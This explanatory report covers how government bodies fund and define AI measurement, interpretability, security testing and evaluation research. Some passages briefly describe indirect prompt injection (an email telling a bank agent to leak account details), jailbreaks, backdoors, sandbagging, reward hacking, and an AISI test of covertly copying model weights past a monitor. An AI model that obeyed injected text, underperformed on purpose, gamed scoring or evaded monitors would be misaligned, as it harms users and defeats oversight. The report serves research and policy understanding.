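# How governments set priorities for AI measurement and evaluation research

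## What is AI measurement and evaluation research, and which government bodies pay for it?

AI measurement and evaluation research is the study of how to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, how it tends to behave, and what happens when people use it. Companies and universities do a good deal of this work. Governments also fund it, both in their own laboratories and through grants and contracts. No government can fund every open problem, so each public body in the field has to set research priorities by deciding which problems get money, staff or access to AI models ahead of others.

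Much of the vocabulary comes from measurement science, or metrology, which is the study of how to measure something validly and state how uncertain the result is. Metrologists have long done this for length, mass and time. Researchers usually measure AI with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare systems.

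### What a score of 90% supports

Suppose a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, correctly answers 90 of the 100 mathematics problems in a benchmark, and someone concludes that it "reasons mathematically". Keller, Steed and Bergman use a nearly identical example in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* to show how a claim can go beyond what a test measured. The benchmark in their example measured accuracy at answering problems, but the claim was about reasoning. Their post appeared on the research blog of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government centre that tests AI models.

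The score shows that this model, given these instructions, correctly answered 90 of these 100 problems under this scoring rule, which is useful to a buyer who needs help with problems of just this sort. Whether it also shows that the model reasons is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A model can reach a right answer by working through the steps, or by reproducing the answer because the problem or a near copy was in the text it learned from. Suppose 60 of the 100 problems had appeared in that text and the model got all 60 right. It would then have solved 30 of the other 40, and that 75% is a better guide than the overall 90% to how it will do on new problems.

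Defending the claim that the model "reasons" would require defining reasoning and then finding evidence that separates it from recall, such as results on problems written after the model's training ended, or grading that checks the working as well as the answer. The claim may well be true, but the 90% alone does not establish it.

The score is also less exact than it looks. If the 100 problems are a random draw from a large stock of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. That gives a 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the model's true success rate in about 95 of 100 such tests) of roughly 84% to 96%. Another model that scores 87% on a test of this size may be just as good. With 1,000 problems, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%. These intervals account only for chance in the selection of problems. The wording of the instructions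 and mistakes in the answer key can also change the score, and adding more problems of the same kind will not reveal either effect.

An average score can also hide which problems a model gets wrong. Two models could both score 90%, even if one fails one time in ten on every type of problem and the other solves all the algebra and none of the geometry. Asking the first model each question several times and taking its most common answer would probably remove many of its errors, but the same method wouldn't help the second.

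Interpreting a score also requires a baseline to compare it with. A score of 90% is unremarkable if secondary-school pupils average 95% on the same problems, but extraordinary if professional mathematicians average 40%. Keller and colleagues note that many evaluations lack such a baseline. They also ask how far results generalise, meaning how well a score in one setting predicts performance in another. For example, a model that does well on examination problems may not be good at checking an engineer's calculations.

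According to the same post, many current evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured, and some published results have no error bars. The post does not give figures for how common either problem is, and it comes from people whose job is to do the research it recommends. It is therefore more an informed opinion, and a fair guide to what one agency thinks is missing, than a survey of the field.

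### Three kinds of work that share a budget

A budget line for "AI evaluation" can fund running tests on a particular model, research into better tests, or research into how models work inside. The last of these belongs to interpretability, the research that makes an AI system's behaviour and inner workings understandable to people.

In the mathematics example, the person running the test reports the 90%. A researcher on test methods works out whether 100 problems are enough and whether they measure reasoning at all. An interpretability researcher examines the model's internal computations while it solves a problem, looking for signs that it is calculating the answer or recalling it. When the developer replaces the model, the test result loses much of its value, but a sound method still applies to the new model. Findings about the old model's inner workings may also apply, depending on how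 similar the two models' designs are.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on methods that CAISI released for public comment in November. Uplift is how much an AI system helps a person with a task, compared with doing it without one. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that the president ordered US agencies in September 2026 to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). CAISI's name has also changed, to CAISSI.

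The centre's list of teams shows how it combines developing tests with running them. Its cyber team tests how well models find and exploit software flaws, while its Applied Systems team checks the tests themselves, for instance by assessing whether a benchmark has construct validity. Two other teams do both. The Frontier Assessment team evaluates models before release and designs new methods, such as ways to measure partial progress on hard tasks, and the chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks and runs them. A single figure for the centre's staff costs would therefore not separate spending on better tests from spending on using existing ones.

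Interpretability can help with measurement. One open question that Keller and colleagues list is when a model's internal activity gives a more reliable reading than its answers do. An earlier US programme called TrojAI applied this idea to security. Its researchers looked for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, partly by analysing the model's numerical weights. TrojAI also covered ways to reduce the danger. Several programmes that fund measurement fund remedies too, so a large budget for "safety" or "security" may include little measurement.

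### The bodies that pay

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States' national measurement institute. Its AI work aims to produce measurements of performance, reliability and security that companies and consumers can trust. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a research unit within NIST that reports directly to the NIST director. It focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the leading developers work with it voluntarily.

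The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to attempt risky research that could matter to national security. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports basic research, much of it at universities. The two agencies worked closely with CAISI to develop a joint programme, AI Forge. According to NSF, the programme covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Control here means techniques that keep an AI system reliably doing what people intend, and adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly under deliberate attack.

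The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) plays a role like DARPA's for the US intelligence agencies. It dates from 2007, according to IARPA. It pays for research that may well fail and passes the results to the agencies that might use them, but has no operational role itself. In the autumn of 2026 it was still seeking new research to fund. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a standing call to companies, with a special focus on cyber and AI security, open until the end of July 2027.

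The UK has two organisations for the work that one does in the United States. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation whose purpose is to give officials a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after release, researches remedies, and awards grants to outside researchers. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that it kept its name through the political changes of 2026. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that the government merged that department with the business department in July.

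The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is Britain's national metrology institute, the counterpart of NIST, and has maintained the country's measurement standards since 1900. It leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, whose launch it scheduled for 10 November 2026. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes a programme that includes research on the foundations of AI testing and help for companies that want to try new ways of checking their systems.

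The European AI Office is the only one of the seven bodies that enforces a law. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and applies the EU's AI Act to the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including one for AI safety, and more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

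### How a problem becomes a priority

The AI Office is also the clearest case of a priority set by law. Its tasks in support of the AI Act include developing "tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating general-purpose models. The office can choose which benchmarks to build first, but it has much less freedom to decide against building them at all.

Ministers can set priorities by instruction, without a new law. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, designated CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then gave CAISI seventeen tasks, which CAISI says range from measurement science to the analysis of global competition. In the UK, the government announced the Centre for AI Measurement on 29 January 2026 and put NPL in charge of it. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund,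 a government scheme to help bring tools for checking AI systems to market. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, records a direct award to NPL for an estimated four years from April 2026, so the work could continue after a change of minister.

Agencies also draw up their own plans. The blog post by Keller and colleagues is a modest example. It presents a first selection of open questions, gives an email address for comments, and offers no funding. AISI publishes a research agenda, and its research areas include misuse of AI in cyber attacks, the strength of developers' safeguards, and the influence of AI systems on people's opinions. An agency can change such a plan, though the plan still has to fit what ministers have asked for.

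The remaining route is a call for proposals, in which the funder names the problems and researchers compete to work on them. IARPA's *BENGAL* is a two-year programme on the weaknesses of language models, and its call offered three topics:

- detecting and reducing hallucinations, the false or ungrounded statements that models produce;
- stopping a model from leaking sensitive information, including secrets that a user could piece together from harmless facts;
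- getting reliable answers out of sources that are biased, incomplete or deliberately corrupted.

Applicants could choose among these and propose their own methods, but a team with a good idea about some other weakness had no obvious place to submit it. Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University and IBM are among the lead participants, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is the programme's testing partner. IARPA published the call in November 2023, closed it the following February, and says the programme begins in 2026. On those dates, IARPA chose the problems more than two years before the main work started, a long time in this field.

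These routes often combine. AI Forge starts with a report that defines critical AI challenges for national security. A forum of industry, university and government participants then identifies and funds university projects that address them. Government sets the broad subject, and industry helps decide which research gets funded.

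## Why do governments pay for this research when AI companies already test their own systems?

Frontier AI developers test their own models, and the largest have budgets that no public laboratory can match. The economic case for also spending public money depends on who benefits when someone develops a better test.

### A method that every firm can use

Suppose a reliable way to test AI models for some weakness would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $1 million to each of 20 firms. A firm that developed it alone would spend $10 million to gain $1 million, so no firm does, even though the method would be worth $20 million to the 20 firms together. They could agree to pay $500,000 each. But a firm that stays out while the other 19 pay still gets the benefit for free, so every firm has a reason to stay out and the agreement may never happen. Economists call this free-riding. The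 method is a public good because one firm's use of it leaves no less for the others, and once it is published, nobody can easily stop non-payers from using it. A government that pays the $10 million and publishes the method produces a net gain of $10 million, minus the cost of raising the tax.

If the method is instead worth 12 to one very large firm, that firm will pay the cost of 10 itself. If it is worth only 0.4 to each of the 20 firms, its total value is 8, and the government would waste money by spending 10 on it. Officials rarely know these values in advance. Some AI test methods are probably worth more than their cost to a single large developer, but that developer may keep the method to itself or fit it to its own products, so the rest of the industry would gain little.

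Economists made this argument about measurement long before governments worried about AI. *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure* (Tassey, 2008) used the word "infratechnologies" for the shared technical tools that an industry depends on, such as test methods, reference data and the specifications that let products work together. Tassey was a senior economist at NIST, which supplies some of these tools, including 29 reference materials for measuring the sulfur in fossil fuels. Instrument makers, oil refiners, power companies and steel producers rely on these materials to calibrate pollution equipment.

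Tassey calls measurement a "quasi-public" good because firms pay for much of it themselves. The semiconductor supply chain spent an estimated $12 billion on measurement between 1996 and 2006 and gained about $51 billion from it. The argument therefore supports public money only for the part that firms share. In AI, that would include a shared method for putting error bars on scores, but not a company's check that its chatbot follows the house style.

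Tassey also accepts that private markets may eventually build the shared tools, but warns that the technology may be obsolete by then. This is a serious worry for AI because it changes so quickly. Government-funded tools could also arrive too late, as the slow start of IARPA's BENGAL programme suggests.

### Estimates of the return

NIST has tried to measure the economic return on its work. Tassey reports an average of $44 in benefits for each dollar of cost across 19 NIST studies. Link and Scott (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, reviewed 17 analyses and listed 20 benefit-to-cost ratios, from 3:1 for calibrating thermocouples to 5,400:1 for a project on injectable bone grafts. An average is a poor summary of ratios that vary this much. Half are below 12:1, but the mean is about 324:1 with the bone graft project and 57:1 without it.

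Most of the benefits in these analyses are costs that firms avoided. Researchers asked firms what they would have spent to replace NIST's work, and what they would have lost if the replacement had been worse. The answers came from few people. The study of radioactive medicines had seven respondents, although they represented every US manufacturer in the programme. None of the analyses gives a confidence interval. Link and Scott think the ratios are too low, because many benefits went uncounted. But NIST sponsored the analyses, and an agency has little reason to commission one about a programme that nobody used.

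The closest case to AI is probably the Advanced Encryption Standard, a method for scrambling data that NIST selected through an open competition and that now protects bank transactions and classified files. A 2018 NIST study estimated its economic benefit at $250 billion, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 29:1 on the most conservative estimate and 1,976:1 for the whole economy. Security expert Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, suggested that the true gain was smaller because people would have adopted other algorithms without the standard. He still agreed that the benefits of a shared, trusted algorithm exceed the cost by orders of magnitude.

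None of these studies concerns AI, and an AI test may not stay useful as long as a sulfur sample. If a method costs 10 and brings benefits of 2 a year, those benefits are worth about 21 over 20 years at the 7% discount rate in NIST's analyses. Over three years they are worth only about 5, which is less than the government spent. A benchmark can become obsolete that fast, because models learn its answers or because all models start to pass. Statistical methods and rules for designing tests should last longer, so the public-good argument is stronger for them than for any particular set of questions.

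### Tests that need secret knowledge

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding document for what is now the AI Security Institute, argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues because "they require access to very sensitive knowledge". For example, to find out whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at and whether the model's advice on them is right. A company without access to that information might not be able to tell whether the model's answers are correct.

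"Only" is too strong for the subject as a whole. The same document describes evaluations of cybercrime, biology and chemistry that draw on expertise "inside and outside of government", and much of the expertise in attacking computer systems is in the private sector. But there is no obvious substitute for the state in work that depends on classified knowledge.

This is mainly an argument for running tests, but it also supports research, because someone has to work out how to test a company's model with government secrets without a leak. The department listed secure ways to prompt or train a model with sensitive data among the tools the institute might build. However, other firms cannot use a classified test and outside scientists cannot check it, so it brings few of the benefits that make a shared method a public good.

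### Developers and their own results

A developer benefits from a good test result and can get one without falsifying anything. If a model solves 80% of a large stock of tasks, its score on a random 100 of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A developer that runs five such tests on different random samples and publishes only the best score will report about 85% on average.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring, and a tester can get one by not trying very hard. Evaluators also underestimate systems by accident, and the department put this problem on the institute's research list.

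AI companies face commercial pressures that may conflict with safety. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Even a developer with safety in its charter has to weigh investors' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its public-benefit purpose.

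The department also complained in 2023 that companies' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency", and that outsiders could not verify their evaluations. Practice still varies widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Anthropic earned the highest grade overall, while OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its index grades companies' practices but does not show that any particular published score is wrong, so it is fair evidence for the complaint about standards but weak evidence of bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that much of the field's data comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success.

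Independent testers can come from outside government. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would address much of the complaint about verification, but only at one company and only for as long as it keeps the offer open. Public funding gives a tester an income that does not depend on the developer.

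Governments also have a stake in the industry's success. The department expected the institute's work to "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI in Britain. DARPA's aims for AI Forge include "American AI dominance". A government laboratory doesn't depend on any one company's sales, but it may still work for ministers who want good news about AI.

### Officials who can judge a test

The department also argues that governments will make effective AI policy only "if they understand the technology better than they do today". It gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

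Officials can learn a lot from published research, but someone who has built and run evaluations is much better placed to notice that a company has tested a model with weak instructions or left out a baseline. Tassey describes a similar overlap in trade policy, where a country needs the same technical expertise to test imported products and to work out whether another country's product rules are really trade barriers.

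This reason is probably strongest in the EU, where the AI Office has to evaluate models to enforce a law. It is weaker for AISI, which is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, so its knowledge affects policy only when somebody else acts on it. The same reason supports employing researchers inside government more than giving grants to universities, since a grant may produce an excellent paper without teaching officials anything.

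### Problems without an early payoff

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a programme guide for university research teams, says public funding is needed because companies don't sell everything the armed forces and intelligence agencies need. Military AI may have to work where lives depend on it, act faster than people can supervise, and meet rigorous certification standards. DARPA says the research problems these needs create "lack immediate commercial payoff", so they are not private industry's main focus and are underfunded. The programme's manager, Matthew Marge, adds in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) that some of this research is hard for a company or university to do alone, because it needs both the scale of a frontier company and the deep, mission-driven work of a university.

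Some of the problems on DARPA's list look commercial, however. One is to build a secure enclosure that stops an AI agent from leaking sensitive data while it works. Another is to record which parts of a system people wrote, which parts AI wrote, and what has changed since the last version. A bank that lets AI agents handle customers' accounts would want both. Fortune similarly writes, under the heading "Safety leads to sales," that business customers care about whether models follow instructions and why they produce the answers they do.

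The key word in DARPA's claim is "immediate". Companies have more reason to work on what next year's customers will want than to fund, for example, a causal account of a model's inner workings that predicts how it will behave under stress. Such research may take years, may fail, and would help competitors if it worked. Link and Scott list high technical risk and a long wait for a product among the standard causes of underinvestment. DARPA does expect an eventual payoff, since it wants to reduce the risk enough for frontier companies to invest in these research directions themselves. The case for public money is therefore stronger for the long-range problems on the list than for the ones customers are already asking about.

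### What the companies spend

One objection to government funding is that AI companies have more resources for this research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and holds $131 billion of it. The company's filing also shows $417 billion in future leases for computing power and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). AI companies also have the models and many of the people who understand them best.

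How much of this goes to safety is harder to find out, and the available figures measure different things:

- **Computing power.** Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share does not measure total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports.
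- **Monitoring.** OpenAI says that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing load, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is a running cost of watching models, and little of it need be research.
- **People.** Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is a columnist's rough estimate.
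- **Publications.** *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts companies' papers and warns that the count has a dubious connection to the effort it is meant to represent.

Any such share also depends on how the person counting classifies the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work makes AI more capable, and concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. And "safety" covers much more than measurement. None of these figures shows what any company spends on better test methods, let alone on methods it shares.

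The case for public funding can hold even when companies have large budgets. In the example of the 20 firms, each firm could afford to pay the 10 and still have no reason to. Access is a more serious difficulty, because researchers need to be able to use a frontier model to study it. AI Forge is meant to give university researchers access to frontier-scale models and computing power, so the public programme depends on the companies' cooperation.

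### Whether companies would have paid anyway

Public money can also replace private spending, which economists call crowding out. Suppose a government spends $10 million on research, and companies then stop spending the $6 million they would otherwise have put into it. The government's $10 million has added only $4 million to total research spending.

A 1958 study measured the return on research into hybrid corn by comparing a world with the new corn to a world without it. Link and Scott argue that if large seed companies would have developed the corn themselves, the public programme should get credit only for the costs it saved those companies. The same reasoning applies to AI. Nobody in the 20-firm example would have paid for the method, so public money wouldn't replace private spending. But even without public funding, a developer may well build a better way to stop AI agents leaking customers'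 data.

The evidence on whether public funding crowds out companies' own research comes from other industries. Link and Scott cite Busom's study of 154 Spanish firms that did research in 1988, about 45% of them with public support. Other things equal, taking part in the public scheme increased the firms' own research effort. That is mildly encouraging, but the scheme supported research inside firms, whereas AI Forge pays for projects led by universities.

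Both AISI and DARPA have a rule against duplication. The department said the institute would focus on research that others cannot or do not take forward, and DARPA says AI Forge will complement commercial work. To apply such a rule, a funder has to know what companies do internally, much of which they keep secret. Link and Scott advise NIST to make sure a significant investment gap exists before it spends anything. That advice is sensible but hard to follow, because economists have defined underinvestment poorly and seldom quantified it, as Tassey (2005) concedes in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*. Companies plausibly spend too little on shared methods for AI measurement, but this claim is mostly unproven for other AI measurement work.

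### Borrowed credibility

A company might also use a government test as advertising. If officials examine a model before the company releases it, customers may assume that the government approved it, whatever the officials found. The risk is greater where access is voluntary, because a government laboratory that needs the company's continued cooperation has a reason to soften its criticism.

AISI's founders anticipated part of this problem. The department said that the institute would not label any system "safe", and warned that evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do. This disclaimer binds the institute, but a company can still mention the test in its publicity and omit the disclaimer. Whether government testing changes what the public believes is a separate question. Officials could make exaggeration harder by publishing what they tested, for how long and with what access,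 although they cannot publish all of these details for tests that rely on secret knowledge.

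## How do governments define interpretability, security testing and evaluation?

How a funder defines a subject affects who gets its money. Reviewers for an interpretability grant programme, for example, have to judge whether a study of how well chatbots explain their own answers belongs there. US and UK bodies have published definitions that overlap a good deal, but a project that suits one programme can still seem out of place in another.

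### Interpretability

DARPA first worked on interpretability under the name Explainable AI (XAI), in a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021, according to the website of XAITK, an explainable AI toolkit. The programme started from the needs of people who use AI systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed questions a user might have, such as why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, and how to correct an error. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha) gave the aim as AI that end users could understand and trust "appropriately", which presumably means trusting it less where it is unreliable.

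XAI covered explainable models and the displays that present explanations, psychological research on what makes an explanation work, and tests in data analytics and autonomous systems. Psychologists could therefore contribute without studying a model's internals, but mathematical research on those internals would have been harder to justify if it produced nothing a user could read.

NIST's early work also concentrated on explanations. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021) proposed that an explainable system should give reasons for its outputs, and that these reasons should be understandable to their audience and correctly reflect how the system works. The system should also recognise its limits. For example, a program that classifies birds should not name a species when shown an apple.

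Suppose a lender's system rejects an application and gives "income too low" as the reason, when it actually relied on the applicant's postcode. The applicant receives a reason they can understand, but the explanation is inaccurate. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy, which is whether the lender was right to refuse the loan. They also point out that an explanation's accuracy and clarity can conflict, since a full account of a system's processing may be unreadable to most people.

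For AI Forge, DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making AI systems' "behavior, decisions, and impacts" understandable to people. The definition covers both a model's internal mechanisms and the behaviour of "black-box" systems, whose internals the investigator cannot see. DARPA wants methods that suit particular users and work in real operations, and wants researchers to measure the methods' effectiveness on benchmarks relevant to military and intelligence missions.

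One of the programme's five interpretability challenges is to identify what inside a model causes its answers. DARPA says many current methods show only that some feature mattered. For example, a model that looks for tanks in satellite images may have an internal signal that rises whenever a tank appears. The signal may produce the answer "tank" or merely accompany it. Researchers can get evidence about which is true by switching the signal off and seeing whether the answer changes. DARPA also wants operators to be able to predict how a mechanism will behave under stress, such as when camouflage hides half the tank.

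Another challenge is finding the cause of failures that appear only after many steps, without access to the model's internals. An AI agent ordering spare parts might misread "dozen" as "unit" at step 3 and order twelve times too many at step 40. An investigator with good records could replay the task with step 3 corrected and check whether the error disappears. DARPA wants tools that monitor systems continuously and keep verifiable records, so that operators can find the cause of a failure and assign responsibility.

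The definition is very broad. "Impacts" could include almost any study of what happens when people use AI. Another of the five challenges is how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, which most other agencies would class as evaluation. In practice, the emphasis on DARPA's goal of AI that is "understandable to its operators" probably narrows the field more than the definition does. A theory of one small network would satisfy the definition, but its author would still have to explain how it could lead to something an operator can use.

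DARPA treats AI control, or keeping systems to what people intend, as a separate area.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, has no heading for interpretability. AISI's researchers use interpretability as a tool for other problems. For instance, they train probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity) to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. CAISI's descriptions of its teams do not mention interpretability, although CAISI helped develop AI Forge. A count of "interpretability projects" would therefore miss some of AISI's work and include some DARPA work that other agencies would classify differently.

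### Security testing

Officials use "security" for at least four different problems. Suppose a bank has an AI agent that reads and answers customers' emails:

- **An attack on the AI system.** A criminal hides instructions in an email, and the agent sends out account details.
- **Misuse by a person.** A fraudster asks the underlying model to write convincing fake invoices.
- **A dangerous capability.** The model is able to find and exploit flaws in banking software, whether or not anyone has asked it to.
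- **Theft of the model.** Someone copies the model and runs it elsewhere.

A defence against one of these threats may do nothing about the others. For example, an agent that ignores every hidden instruction may still write fake invoices for anyone who asks openly.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed official taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to stop other people using a system, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, it adds "misuse enablement", which means getting round the restrictions set by the system's owner. The standard example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

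They also ask what the attacker controls. To poison a model, an attacker has to get bad examples into its training data or tamper with the model itself. The criminal with the hidden instructions only needs to put text where the agent will read it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection, and it works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

The taxonomy includes misuse only when the user circumvents a restriction. But AISI found with AgentHarm, its benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, that leading models were surprisingly willing to carry out malicious requests without any jailbreak. Such requests aren't attacks in NIST's sense, but AISI counts them as misuse and tests for them directly. In one evaluation, it sent models many requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and a language model graded each reply as substantial help,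 unsubstantial help or a refusal. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, also worked on misuse in this broader sense. Its *Guidelines* (2024) page lists draft advice to developers on the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm.

CAISI now assigns attacks on systems and dangerous capabilities to different teams. Its Agent Security team studies hijacked agents, poisoned data and jailbreaks, while its cyber team and its chemistry and biology team test what models can do. Agent Security also covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in how people score its work, even though this can happen without an attacker. Slides from NIST (2026) separate CAISI's general tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics from its national security tests of "dual-use" capabilities, which have both useful and harmful applications. Finding software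 flaws, for example, is dual-use because people need the same skill to repair software as to attack it.

These distinctions affect how a tester should interpret a refusal. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for help with cyber attacks, refuses 70 and completes 24 of the other 30. Someone testing safeguards can report a 70% refusal rate, but someone testing capabilities cannot conclude that the model can do only 24% of the tasks, because it might have been able to complete many of those it refused. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, notes in its guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that a tester looking for the upper limit of a capability may need to change the prompts to reduce refusals.

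A strong result on a capability test is not an estimate of harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber attacks from start to finish. The UK government says AISI's published findings on frontier models come from controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk. For harm to follow, someone has to want to attack, get the model to cooperate, and defeat any defences the target has.

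Theft gets less attention in these documents. The taxonomy covers model extraction, in which an attacker learns about a model's design or parameters by sending it queries. It leaves break-ins on the platforms that run AI systems to conventional cybersecurity, so it does not cover an attacker who copies a model from a company's server. AISI has built a test for a more unusual case, theft by an AI system. The test checks whether a model can copy another model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, while doing a legitimate task and without alerting a monitor.

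| Meaning of security | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST taxonomy) | CAISI teams | AISI research agenda | DARPA (AI Forge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the AI system | Main subject | Agent Security | Safeguard research | Adversarial robustness |
| Misuse by people | Only by getting round restrictions | Jailbreak tests | Cyber and criminal misuse; safeguard research | No separate challenge |
| Dangerous capabilities | Not covered | Cyber, chemistry and biology, and frontier teams | Tests in several risk areas | No separate challenge |
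| Theft of the model | Only by querying the model | Not listed | Theft by AI systems | No separate challenge |

The gaps are not necessarily mistakes, since conventional cybersecurity agencies have long experience of stopping intruders. But a minister cannot tell from the phrase "AI security testing" which of the four problems an agency works on.

### Evaluation

NIST usually uses "evaluation" as part of the phrase "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. *Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025), NIST's outline of a future standard, uses evaluation as the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria, using a defined and documented method that may or may not involve numbers. Testing is one method of evaluation, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system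 meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use.

Suppose a hospital orders a program to transcribe consultations and specifies that it must get 95% of words right in a quiet room. The supplier tests it and gets 96%, so it passes verification. Doctors then use it on noisy wards, where it keeps missing drug names, so it fails validation. If the hospital learned this by systematically interviewing doctors, the interviews would be evaluation but not testing.

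This broad definition suits NIST, which has evaluated automated systems since it began work on fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. Its work covers measurement science, evaluations, guidelines and voluntary standards. However, NIST has not yet settled its vocabulary. In August it was still asking the public how to define the four terms through *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building assessments around an organisation's own goals.

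AISI uses "science of evaluations" more narrowly, to mean developing rigorous techniques for measuring what frontier AI systems can do. Its researchers check the claims and methods behind evaluations, including AISI's own, and try to predict a new model's capabilities before anyone tests it. Much of the work is statistical. If a model attempts only five very long tasks and solves two, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 77%. AISI is exploring hierarchical Bayesian models, which narrow such estimates by using results from related tasks and other AI models. The narrower estimates depend on the assumption that those tasks and AI models are similar.

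NIST would class the hospital's trial as an ordinary evaluation, but the trial would not fit well in AISI's science of evaluations unless it produced a method that also worked for frontier models. AISI's statistical research would fit easily within NIST's measurement science. AISI studies how people use and respond to AI under other headings.

The International Network's guide uses "evaluation" in a third way, to mean a set of tasks that a tester presents to a model. A footnote warns that many people call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. An agency that tests a model on three sets of tasks in one exercise has run three evaluations under the guide's definition but only one under the other, so it could triple the number it reports by switching definitions.

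Written guidance covers some kinds of evaluation much better than others. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance on automated benchmarks, and the network's guide also concentrates on evaluations that software can grade. The guide leaves out adversarial testing, uplift studies, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. CAISI says it expects to write guidelines for more types. Starting with the cheapest and most common kind is reasonable, but the network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score.

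### One proposal under several definitions

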